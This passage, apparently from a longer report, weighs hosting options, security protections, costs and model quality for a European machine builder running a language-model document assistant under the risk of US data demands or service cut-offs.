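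But the copy doesn't improve, so the machine builder would still be using the 2026 version while competitors moved to better ones. This might not matter for years for its document assistant, because the facts come from the archive and the company can add new reports to the database at any time. It would matter sooner for programming or security work, where models are improving quickly. The program that runs the model also needs security updates. Much of this software is open source, so engineers anywhere can repair it, but the drivers for American chips come mainly from the chip makers.

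Governments could also restrict open weights. The Biden administration briefly put the weights of some advanced models on the export control list, though not those already public, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. The French AI and Digital Council warns that a bill under discussion in Congress could limit the sharing of weights. Such a law would mostly affect future models, but it could still create legal trouble for a German company that does business in the US. The company might also not want to be seen using a model the US government has restricted.

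Replacement chips are the hardest part to secure. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposed the June order, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical bottleneck. Chips have one because customs officers can stop shipments and inspectors can check serial numbers. The rescinded Biden rule also restricted exports of AI chips and treated much of eastern Europe less favourably than western Europe. Under that rule, the machine builder could have bought chips freely for its headquarters in Germany but would have faced limits on chips for a plant in Poland.

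Chips that a company already owns keep working under an export ban, often for years. The ban would cause problems when a chip failed or the company wanted to serve more users. The machine builder could keep a spare server, or choose a model small enough to run on several makers' hardware. It could also go back to renting a model from a European host, but that host probably also uses American chips and would have trouble replacing them at the same time.

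## Hosting options and what each protects against

The machine builder has five hosting options: a US provider's European region, a separately run "sovereign" cloud built on US technology, a European provider's service, an open-weight model on rented machines, or an open-weight model on its own machines. It can't buy some products sold as sovereign, because they are only for public bodies or French operators of critical services.

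### A US provider's European region

The machine builder could use a model directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft's or Amazon's European data centres. Either way, a US-controlled company runs the model on servers in the EU. Microsoft has announced that it will process customers' AI data entirely inside its EU Data Boundary, and that customers in 15 countries will be able to have data from Copilot, its office assistant, processed in their own country.

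Using a US provider's European data centre keeps the data in Europe, but a US court can still order the parent company to produce whatever it stores, and the parent can still stop the service. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* describes two controls meant to reduce these risks. With Data Guardian, European residents control access to Microsoft's European systems, and tamper-evident logs record that access. With External Key Management, customers keep their encryption keys on their own devices. In May 2026, Microsoft still marked at least one of its sovereign controls as "coming soon".

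Data Guardian should help protect against a careless or dishonest engineer outside Europe. It offers less protection against a court order, because the Europeans who control access still work for a US-controlled company.

### What customer-held keys protect

A cloud service normally encrypts a stored file with one key, then encrypts that key with a master key. The customer can keep the master key on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Each time the service needs the file, it must have the device decrypt the file's key. heise's *Sovereign by customer request* names Utimaco, Thales and Futurex as makers of suitable devices for Microsoft's cloud.

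If files are encrypted with a key that only the customer's device can unlock, a thief who copies the provider's disks can't read them. Neither can an investigator with a warrant, as long as the device doesn't unlock the key. A customer who leaves the provider can disconnect the device, which makes any forgotten copies unreadable. But during normal use the device has to unlock the key throughout the day, and the provider's software can read the files whenever it does.

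A language model can't normally work on encrypted text. It splits a prompt into pieces of words, looks up a vector for each piece and multiplies the vectors by its weights. Good encryption makes text look random, so the model would look up the wrong vectors and produce nonsense. The server therefore has to decrypt the prompt first, which leaves the prompt and any attached files readable in its memory for the few seconds the model takes to answer. Fully homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, but it is far too slow for everyday use with large models.

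Customer-held keys would therefore protect the machine builder's archive at Microsoft but not its prompts. If the provider stores no prompts, anyone who wanted them would have to capture them while the model is processing them. This is harder than reading a log, and US criminal investigators would normally need a wiretap order to do it.

### Separately run clouds with US technology

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in Brandenburg in January 2026, and Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in it, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe*. Any company can use it. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says customers need a new account because the cloud is separate from Amazon's other clouds. Only EU residents working in the EU run it, and AWS is gradually moving to a staff made up only of EU citizens. EU customers sign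 with Amazon's Luxembourg company, and an addendum to the ordinary terms contains promises about data location, independent operation and law enforcement requests. Constellation Research's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud available with EU AWS Local Zones on deck* reports that the cloud includes Bedrock, AWS's service for ready-made models.

The cloud's weak point is that Amazon owns the four German companies that run it, and can normally give their managing directors any lawful instruction. One of the two directors also heads AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. AWS calls the advisory board independent, but three of its five members are Amazon employees. A US judge might well conclude that Amazon controls the data.

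AWS has a better technical defence because it designed Nitro, the hardware and software under its virtual machines, so that even its own operators can't see what a customer is running. NCC Group, a security firm hired by AWS, reviewed the design and found no mechanism for AWS staff to read customers' content. AWS argues that it can hand over only what it can technically access. If the machine builder ran an open-weight model on one of these virtual machines, AWS would have trouble producing the builder's prompts. The builder would still be trusting AWS not to change the design.

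Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* reports that the cloud can keep running without a connection to infrastructure outside the EU, which would help after a cable failure. It's less clear what would happen if the US government ordered Amazon to stop the service, because the people in Brandenburg would have to defy Amazon to keep it running. A US developer can also withdraw its model from a European data centre, as Anthropic did in June.

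Clouds with European owners are in a stronger legal position. S3NS, the Thales-controlled cloud that runs Google's technology, has the French SecNumCloud qualification. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) certifies for three years that the service offers protection from non-European law. According to Abilian, a French software company that scores clouds on sovereignty, S3NS runs the cloud and checks every update, but Google decides how the technology develops and when services such as its Gemini models become available. In March 2026, *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) still listed the foundations of Vertex AI, Google's AI platform, as planned, so a customer that wanted a language model there would probably have had to install one itself.

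The machine builder may soon have a similar option in Germany. Thales is building a German version of the S3NS cloud and expects to open it to all customers by the end of 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud*. Google Cloud describes this type of cloud as physically and logically isolated from its public cloud.

Bleu, the French cloud that Orange and Capgemini own equally, licenses Microsoft's technology. It became generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the end of the year (Clapaud, 2026, *Le cloud Bleu est là*). But the machine builder can't use it. When the European Commission examined the joint venture, the owners planned to sell only to French operators of vital or essential services. Abilian gives Bleu 200 points out of 200 for keeping data in Europe but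 only 50 out of 200 for AI, because Bleu would probably offer non-European models on Nvidia chips, though Abilian has low confidence in the AI score.

Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, also runs Microsoft technology, but for Germany's public sector. Delos owns the infrastructure and operates the platform (Delos Cloud, 2024). In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees that would launch on Delos in 2026 (SAP, 2025). SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and hoped to offer the service to other industries later. The Delos customers described in BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks* (July 2026) were running pilots.

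For the AI platform that SAP and OpenAI plan to launch, losing the model is a bigger risk than US access to data. The US government could order OpenAI to withdraw the model, and SAP has no frontier model of its own to replace it. The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform* questions how sovereign the service can be when it runs on Azure, since the CLOUD Act covers data held by American companies. This worry seems a little misplaced, because Microsoft doesn't operate Delos, which hosts the service, and so should have little to hand over.

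Delos has planned for losing access to Microsoft's technology. It signed an agreement with Microsoft to keep business running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe, and another with Bleu on mutual help in a crisis (Delos Cloud, 2025). According to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, the platform can run without software updates in an emergency, but this works only until someone finds a serious flaw that Delos can't repair without Microsoft.

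### A European provider's service

Mistral is the most obvious European alternative. Since August 2026, it has let customers choose whether their inference runs in Europe or the United States (Mistral AI, 2026). However, "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors", which are other companies that handle customers' data on Mistral's behalf, may take place outside the chosen region.

Before signing, the machine builder should find out which companies these are, who owns them and what they receive. A support company that sees only account names is a small risk. But if a US company receives whole prompts, a US warrant could force it to hand them over, even though the machine builder chose a French provider. Mistral's business in the United States might also give US courts some power over Mistral itself.

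The US government can't switch off Mistral's European service as directly as it switched off Fable 5, because Mistral isn't a US company. The service can still have ordinary outages. Mistral is testing a Priority Tier with guaranteed uptime, but such guarantees usually entitle customers to a credit after an outage rather than prevent one.

A young model developer is also more likely than Microsoft to go bankrupt or be bought. Open weights make this less serious, since the machine builder could take an open Mistral model to another host. Most of Mistral's customers already run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. Mistral is also starting to host other developers' open models, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. A customer that uses only open models at Mistral can leave fairly easily, but one that depends on a closed model must find and test a substitute.

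### An open-weight model on rented European hardware

When a company rents hardware, it installs the model itself and decides what to log, when to update and who may log in. The host supplies the machines, electricity and network. It doesn't need to see any prompts, and no model provider is involved.

German companies have several hosts to choose from. Deutsche Telekom runs an AI data centre in Munich with Nvidia, and MyBusinessFuture's *Telekom and NVIDIA Launch Europe's First Sovereign Industrial AI Cloud in Munich* reports that Telekom wants small and medium-sized firms as customers too. Telekom also offers T Cloud Public, a general cloud it promotes as an independent European environment. OVHcloud obtained the SecNumCloud qualification for a new public cloud platform in September 2026, according to Boero's *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*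 (2026).

Deutsche Telekom is a European company, but it controls T-Mobile US, one of the largest American mobile networks, so US authorities have some leverage over the group. That leverage doesn't necessarily let them obtain prompts from Munich. The machine builder should ask whether anyone at the American subsidiary can log in to the systems there.

The host's administrators are a more ordinary concern. Many customers rent virtual machines, which share a physical server under a control program called a hypervisor. Someone who controls the hypervisor can normally copy a virtual machine's memory, including any prompt the model is processing. Renting a whole server removes the hypervisor and the other customers, but the host's staff still have physical access to the machine.

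### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to keep the host out of the memory as well. Suppose the machine builder rents a server with a recent Nvidia GPU and a processor from Intel or AMD. A protected request works roughly like this:

1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read.
2. The GPU starts in a protected mode and sets up an encrypted connection with the virtual machine.
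3. The machine builder's software sends a fresh random number and asks for attestation, which is cryptographic proof of what software is running. The processor and the GPU each return a signed report with digital fingerprints of their firmware and settings. The processor's report also covers the virtual machine's starting software. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
4. The machine builder's software checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If someone has added a program that copies prompts, the fingerprints won't match and the process stops.
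5. If everything matches, the machine builder opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine and sends the prompt.
6. The virtual machine passes the prompt to the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts it in its protected memory, computes the answer and returns it the same way.

While the model runs, the text is readable only inside the protected area. The host sees encrypted traffic and can measure its volume.

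Confidential computing slows language models only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested several models with and without it, and found that it reduced performance by less than 7% for most typical requests and by almost nothing for larger models and long texts. The calculations ran at nearly full speed, and most of the delay came from encrypting data moving between the processor and the GPU. Larger models slow down less because they do more calculation for each piece of data they move. Yin co-founded Phala, which sells confidential computing, but the explanation makes technical sense. The tests don't establish how well a model spread over many GPUs would perform.

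Physical access is the main known weakness of confidential computing. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys that the processor uses for attestation. An attacker with such keys can make an unprotected machine look protected, including by Nvidia's GPU protection. Intel and AMD don't promise to stop this kind of physical attack, which the host's own staff are best placed to attempt.

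Attestation also proves only which software is running, so the check will still pass if the approved software writes prompts to an unencrypted log. And the customer has to trust the American chip makers, because the check relies on their certificates.

Confidential computing is still worth having on rented machines, because it stops a curious administrator or a hacker who has broken into the host's control system from reading the data. It would not be enough on its own to protect the bearing preload if the machine builder distrusted the host itself. It also doesn't prevent cut-offs, since the host can turn off the server.

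### The company's own machines

If the machine builder runs the model on its own servers, it doesn't depend on a host. A foreign government that wants the company's prompts has to approach the company itself or break in. The company's administrators can still read the servers' memory, so it needs to decide whom to trust with that access.

A company can also run a US supplier's cloud software on hardware it owns. Microsoft (2026) announced in February that customers could run large models this way on Nvidia GPUs, fully disconnected from Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft supports the installation and supplies updates. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* reports that Microsoft presents the disconnected version as a way to keep working during an interruption.

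In *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local*, Ducellier (October 2026) judged Microsoft's latest additions useful for resilience but argued that they leave customers exposed to US law. This argument is right about licences and updates, which the US government could stop, but less convincing about data, because Microsoft can't hand over prompts from a disconnected server it can't access.

### Comparing the five

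| Arrangement | Foreign data demands | Provider access | Service cut-off | Supplier failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US provider's EU region | US orders can reach stored data. Zero retention and customer-held keys leave less to find. | The provider's systems can read prompts while the model works. | A US order can stop the service at once. | The big providers are unlikely to fail, but they do retire old models. |
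| Separately run cloud with US technology | Good protection if the operator has European owners, uncertain if it belongs to a US company. | EU-based staff run it, with tighter controls. | It may run for a while without its US supplier, but could lose US models. | The operator needs the US supplier's licences and updates. |
| European provider's service | Mainly European orders, plus US ones through sub-processors or US business. | The provider's systems can read prompts. | US orders have a less direct effect. | Smaller providers may fail. Open models are easy to move. |
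| Open-weight model on rented European hardware | Depends on the host's owners and US business. The host need not store prompts. | Administrators can copy memory, unless confidential computing stops them. | The host can stop the machine, but the company can take the model elsewhere. | The company can move to another host. |
| Open-weight model on the company's own machines | Only orders addressed to the company. | No outside provider has access, unless the company allows remote maintenance. | Nobody outside can stop a disconnected machine. | The model keeps running, but repairs and updates may stop. |

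No arrangement is best in every column for every company. The last arrangement looks strongest in the table, but the table doesn't include the work of securing and repairing the system.

The machine builder could use a US provider's EU region with zero retention for most of the archive and keep the vector database in-house. It could send the preload and the turbine maker's drawings to an open-weight model on its own machine. That model could also take over if a foreign government cut off access to the US provider's model.

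Questions that need both ordinary and confidential documents are difficult to route. If an engineer asks why a spindle overheated, the search might find nine ordinary test reports and one confidential page listing the preload. The software should then send the whole question to the company's own model. This requires a confidentiality label on every chunk and a rule that the strictest label found determines which model is used. Labelling decades of files is tedious, but the company could start by sending everything from the spindle department's folders to its own model and relax the rule later.

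If the machine builder doesn't want to buy hardware, rented European machines with confidential computing are a fair second choice for most of the sensitive documents. The AWS sovereign cloud makes sense if the company already uses Amazon's tools and mainly wants European staff and separate operation, but less so if its main worry is a US order to Amazon.

### Is "sovereign" just a label?

Critics accuse sellers of using the word "sovereign" for products that leave the main problem in place. When Microsoft and Mistral expanded their alliance in July 2026, they promoted it as a way for the most sensitive organisations to get "sovereign" AI. Belfiore (2026), in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue*, objects that the agreement doesn't meet France's precise legal definition of the word. AWS's sovereign cloud invites similar suspicion because an outside auditor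 checks it against criteria that AWS wrote.

The critics are right that a buyer can pay extra and still have the problem it wanted to solve. Delos charges public bodies 15% more than Microsoft's German list price. That may be good value for German staff and jurisdiction, but the buyer still depends on Microsoft's software. A company that buys a US-owned sovereign cloud because it fears US orders may get very little for its money.

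Partial protection can still be useful. If only European staff can access the systems, fewer people can misuse them. If a cloud can run for three months without its American supplier, its customers have three months to move. Writing about Delos, BTW Media says sovereignty "reduces some risks but concentrates others", because the customer now depends on SAP, Microsoft and the IT company Arvato Systems each doing its part.

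I'd side with the reply, as long as the seller is specific. The machine builder can ask each seller what would happen if a US court ordered its parent company or main supplier to hand over a prompt, or if the US government ordered that company to stop supplying the service. A good seller can say who would receive the order, what that company could technically do and how long the service would last. A certificate can help with the answer but isn't always relevant. SecNumCloud, for example, covers cloud hosts, so a disconnected Mistral model in the machine builder's own server room would neither have nor need the qualification.

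### What owned hardware still depends on

Even in its own server room, the machine builder would probably use a GPU designed by Nvidia and a processor designed by Intel or AMD, all US companies. A modern Nvidia GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the owner can't install its own. Some members of Congress have proposed making exported AI chips report their location. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. Customers can't fully check this, but a server without an internet connection couldn't receive a remote command.

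The driver, which lets the operating system use the GPU, also comes from Nvidia. Nvidia publishes part of the driver's source code, but much of CUDA, the software most AI programs use to run calculations on Nvidia chips, remains closed. AMD's equivalent is mostly open source, which would make it easier for Europeans to maintain after a cut-off. Switching to it means buying different chips and retesting the assistant.

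The program that runs the model is easier to secure. vLLM, a popular one that began at the University of California, Berkeley, is open source, so the machine builder may keep and change its copy. But engineers usually download such programs from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and model weights from Hugging Face, another US company. In 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions. The machine builder should keep its own copies of the weights, drivers and any other software needed to rebuild the system.

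Updates are a harder problem. The machine builder needs them to fix known security flaws, but each one lets a supplier put new code on its server, so installing them all automatically means trusting the supplier completely. The company can first test each update on a spare machine and keep the previous version. If the server has no internet connection, the company can usually wait a few weeks safely before installing an update.

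The company can look for forgotten dependencies by disconnecting the building from the internet one weekend and restarting the assistant. The model may load but be unusable because the engineers log in through Microsoft's cloud.

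## The cost and quality of self-hosted models

Running every request on its own servers would cost the machine builder about $54,000 a month, while Mistral would do the same work for about $7,000, a difference of roughly $9 per employee. The company would also have to use a model some months behind the best closed ones. These figures depend heavily on how much the staff use the assistant and which service the company would otherwise buy.

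### How much memory the model needs

Suppose each of the 5,000 employees sends 20 requests per working day. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge by the token. If each request uses 3,500 tokens for the question and the retrieved passages and 500 for the answer, the company uses 400 million tokens a day, or 8.4 billion in a month of 21 working days. Over an eight-hour day, that averages about 3.5 requests and 13,900 tokens a second.

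A GPU works quickly only with data in its own memory, so a model's parameters have to fit there. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A parameter usually takes two bytes after training, but developers often shrink it to one byte or half a byte. This is called quantisation, and it usually reduces accuracy slightly. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at two bytes each and 35 GB at half a byte.

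DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026, mixes several formats. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, gives the size of each part:

| Part of the model | Stored numbers (billions) | Bytes each | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, which do most of the calculation | 557 | 0.5 | 279 |
| Lookup tables for short word sequences | 197 | 1 | 197 |
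| Attention and other shared layers | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Input and output layers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Scaling factors for the compressed weights | 24 | 1 | 24 |

That makes about 511 GB. vLLM adds a fifth for working space and sets the minimum at 614 GB. A server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB. A buyer who assumed two bytes per parameter would plan for about 1,500 GB. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a cost model for companies adopting AI, makes this assumption and describes the resulting number of GPUs as an upper bound.

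DeepSeek's model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only a few of its parts for each token. Each layer has 384 experts, and the model uses six of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. It therefore calculates with about 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. This makes it fast for its size but doesn't save memory, because the next token may need any of the other experts.

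The model also needs a cache. While it works on a request, it stores intermediate results for every token so far, to avoid calculating them again for each new word. The cache takes this much memory:

cache = bytes per token × tokens per request × requests in progress

If an answer takes 20 seconds and 3.5 requests arrive each second, about 70 are in progress at any time. DeepSeek reports a main cache of 890 bytes per token, so 70 requests of 4,000 tokens need only about 0.25 GB. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model with a more conventional design, stores about 328,000 bytes per token. It would need 92 GB for the same requests, more than its weights take at one byte per parameter. If staff paste whole manuals into an older model, the company can run out of memory even though the weights fit.

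The best European model, Mistral Large 4, is bigger. Released in October 2026, it has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, says in its guide *Mistral Large 4* that the model needs 1.2 TB of memory at one byte per parameter and 630 GB at half a byte. An eight-GPU H200 server can hold the half-byte version but not the one-byte version. Unsloth also offers a 378 GB version at a quarter of a byte per parameter, which it says keeps 95% of the original's accuracy.

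### Whether one server can keep up

Only about 1,700 of the 13,900 tokens a second belong to answers. Answer tokens take longer because a model can process a whole prompt at once but generates its answer a few tokens at a time.

A server generates much more text per second when it works on many answers at once. vLLM reports a test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on a workstation with a single GB300, one of Nvidia's newest GPUs, where part of the model had to stay in slower memory. It generated about 90 tokens a second for one user and about 420 in total for 16 simultaneous users. An eight-GPU server that holds the whole model in fast memory should manage 1,700 tokens a second, though the company would have to test this with its own documents. It should also test two or three times that rate, since staff don't spread their questions evenly over the day.

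DeepSeek V4.1 Flash generates reasoning tokens before it answers unless the machine builder turns this off. Users may not see these tokens, but they take as long to generate as any others. With 2,000 tokens of reasoning per request, the servers would have to generate about 8,700 tokens a second. The machine builder might turn reasoning off for simple searches and keep it for questions that need several steps.

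### What a token costs

The cost per token of a self-hosted model is its total monthly cost divided by the tokens it processes that month. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of what different models cost to run, estimates that a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs costs $1.013 million over five years, or about $16,900 a month, including power, cooling and maintenance. The machine builder also needs a second server in case the first one fails, and people to run them. If two engineers cost the company $10,000 a month each, the total is $53,800 a month. At 8.4 billion tokens a month, the cost is $6.40 per million tokens.

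Mistral lists two sets of prices for Large 4. The lower set is $0.68 per million tokens read and $2.09 per million written, the same prices that *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reported in November. With seven tokens read for every one written, the average is $0.86 per million, so the machine builder would pay about $7,200 a month. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and more expensive American model, costs $3 and $15, or $4.50 on average, so the same work would cost $37,800 a month.

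Self-hosting starts to pay at a break-even volume of

V = F / (p − v)

where F is the fixed monthly cost, p the price per token of the bought service and v the extra cost of processing one more token on one's own machines. The server cost already includes electricity, so v is close to zero here. Against Mistral's price, the machine builder would have to process about 63 billion tokens a month to break even, more than seven times its actual volume. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 it would need 12 billion, which is much closer.

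The next table shows how use changes the comparison. The self-hosted system costs $53,800 a month in every row.

| Requests per employee per day | Tokens a month | Self-hosting, per million tokens | Monthly bill at Mistral's price | Monthly bill at Sonnet 4.5's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 billion | $128 | $360 | $1,900 |
| 5 | 2.1 billion | $26 | $1,800 | $9,500 |
| 20 | 8.4 billion | $6.40 | $7,200 | $37,800 |
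| 200 | 84 billion | $0.64 | $72,000 | $378,000 |

Few people will type 200 questions a day, but software agents that work through long tasks can easily use as many tokens as 200 questions would. Two servers could perhaps handle the workload in the last row if much of it ran overnight. Otherwise the company would need more servers.

Low use makes self-hosting expensive because the costs hardly fall when the servers are idle. An office that is open eight hours a day, 21 days a month, is open only 23% of the time, so its servers would be idle for most of the month even if they were fully used during office hours. A provider can fill those idle hours with work for customers in other time zones and with work that isn't urgent.

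Renting by the hour avoids some of this waste. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a comparison of methods for searching and sorting text, used a March 2026 price of $2.49 an hour for an Nvidia H100. Eight of these have just enough memory for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If eight were also fast enough, the machine builder could rent them only during working hours for about $3,300 a month. With the same two engineers, the total would be about $23,300, well below the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but three times Mistral's. Most of that would go on staff, so a company that already employs people who run similar servers has an advantage. A European host with guaranteed capacity would probably charge more than this American price.

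The company could save money by doing without the second server or by giving the job to someone in the IT department who has other duties, but either choice becomes a problem when something breaks. In a developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of respondents in western Europe and Israel named maintenance and updates as a challenge with open models, and the same share named the complexity of deployment. Developers who had given up on open models complained of operational problems like these more often than those who still used them, while both groups complained about cost about equally often.

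Future prices are uncertain. The price of a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly sixtyfold in 45 months, according to Mozilla. If Mistral halved its price, the machine builder's break-even volume would double, and the builder would still own servers it had planned to use for five years. But prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek multiplied its price for written tokens by 2.3 to 4.6. A company with its own servers knows its costs in advance, which a cautious finance director may value.

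### Why published estimates differ so much

Some studies find that self-hosting costs a tiny fraction of a commercial service. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested small models on gaming graphics cards and put the cost at $0.001 to $0.005 per million tokens for short requests, at least 40 times cheaper than budget services. These figures count only electricity. The price of the card, spread over two years, adds $0.01 to $0.05 per million, and the comparison leaves out wages. For a small firm that processes 100 million tokens a month, an employee who costs $10,000 a month and spends a tenth of their time on the system would add $10 per million.

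In the same study, lengthening the prompt from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of context raised the cost of retrieval from $0.03 to $0.14 per million tokens. A machine builder that retrieves three good passages will therefore need less hardware than one that retrieves thirty to be safe.

Older studies also assume slower hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) priced a system for Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, at $240,000 for 16 A100 GPUs. It assumed the system would generate 800 tokens a second for 176 hours a month, or about 507 million tokens. The machine builder's answers alone come to 1.05 billion tokens a month, so the company would need two such systems and a spare. Newer GPUs and faster models have made this estimate too pessimistic for a busy company.

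*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) found that, on the same hardware, a token cost 17.5 times as much at one request per second as at full capacity. At 3.5 requests per second, the machine builder would be nearer the expensive end of that range. The paper criticises public cost calculators for ignoring utilisation and mentions two academic studies that assumed it was 80% or 100%. *The Reasoning Tax*, the source of the server price above, likewise warns that commercial services may remain cheaper for companies with low or irregular use.

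Spheron, which rents out GPUs, put the break-even point for self-hosting Mistral's earlier models between 350 million and 1.6 billion tokens a day, which it says is more than a single cluster of servers can process. It concludes that self-hosting makes sense for control over data but doesn't save money. This conclusion is fairly credible because Spheron would profit from the opposite one. The machine builder's 400 million tokens a day would fall near the bottom of the break-even range.

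### How far open-weight models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a long-running index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a score a closed model had reached about three months earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was about six months behind. A company that refuses to use Chinese models is therefore about twice as far behind the closed models as one that accepts them.

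Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. Its *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for visual and spatial reasoning, which it tested with photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not. The machine builder's archive is also private, so the longer estimate may better predict how a model will perform on it.

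A company with only one server is even further behind, because the largest open-weight models need more memory than one server has. In September 2026, the best open model trailed the leader by three points on another Artificial Analysis index. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23.

Mistral Large 4 does well against other open-weight models at programming. When Mistral released the weights on 29 October, it reported a score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. The Chinese models GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 scored 40%, 31% and 21%. On FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a software project would accept the model's changes, Mistral's model scored 19.7% and DeepSeek's 19.3%. DeepSeek's model led on a cybersecurity index, 57% to 51%. Mistral selected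 these comparisons, and the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro came out six days after Mistral's release.

The gap to the closed models is much wider. Mistral itself reports that human graders who compared programming answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Mistral Large 4 in 78% of cases. Maier calls Mistral Large 4 "mid-pack". It is still a big step forward for European buyers. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives it 26 points on a broad index of difficult tasks, compared with 5 for Mistral Medium 3.5, the company's previous best model on that index.

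### Where the gap matters

For the machine builder's document assistant, the gap hardly matters. When an engineer asks which grease a bearing needs and the search finds the right page, a good open-weight model will usually copy the answer correctly. A better model can't help if the search finds the wrong page. The gap hardly matters for translating a manual or sorting complaints by machine type either.

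Open models come closer to closed ones in programming. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but that only closed models succeed often enough at tasks of eight to twelve hours. Open models reach that level about four months later.

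The gap is largest in expert office work and very long documents. In a test of professional tasks, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means its answer would win about 63% of direct comparisons. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Retrieval mostly avoids this weakness, because the model sees only a few pages at a time. Questions about assembly drawings have no such easy workaround, and Epoch's furniture test suggests that a self-hosted model would make more mistakes with them. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag makes a large difference.

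A small difference in quality can cost more than the servers. If an hour of an employee's time costs $60, and a weaker model wastes one minute of each employee's working day, the machine builder loses $105,000 a month, nearly twice the cost of the whole self-hosted system. The company should try both models on a few hundred real questions before it compares prices. If the engineers can't tell the answers apart, self-hosting costs only the extra $9 per employee.

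### Dividing the work between models

A company can use different models for different tasks. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, though that figure doesn't show how they divided the work. The machine builder could choose a model based on how sensitive the documents are, as with the confidentiality labels described earlier, or how difficult the task is.

A question's difficulty is harder to judge in advance. The simplest method is a fixed rule for each application: the translation tool always uses the small model, for example, and the programming tool always uses the large one. A company can also train a small classifier to predict which questions the small model will get wrong. Or it can send every question to the small model first, check the answer automatically and send the question to the large model if the check fails. Automatic checks work well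 for program code, which the software can run, but badly for summaries, because a fluent mistake looks much like a correct answer.

Suppose 10% of the machine builder's requests involve confidential documents. Mistral Small 4, with 119 billion parameters, could answer them locally. vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603* runs it on two GPUs. At $2.49 per GPU per hour, running two GPUs and a spare pair around the clock would cost about $7,300 a month, and half an engineer's time would add $5,000. Sending the other 90% of requests to Mistral would cost $6,500. The monthly total of $18,800 is about $2.30 more per employee than sending everything to Mistral, and much less than self-hosting everything.

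The local model would be much weaker, however. Mistral Small 4 scores 4 on the index, compared with 26 for Large 4. The index consists of difficult tasks, so the smaller model may still be able to answer simple questions about documents, but the company should test this first. Other small models may do better. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called Qwen 3.8 27B "truly astonishing" after comparing it with models many times its size. At one byte per parameter, Qwen needs only 27 GB, so it fits on a single GPU.

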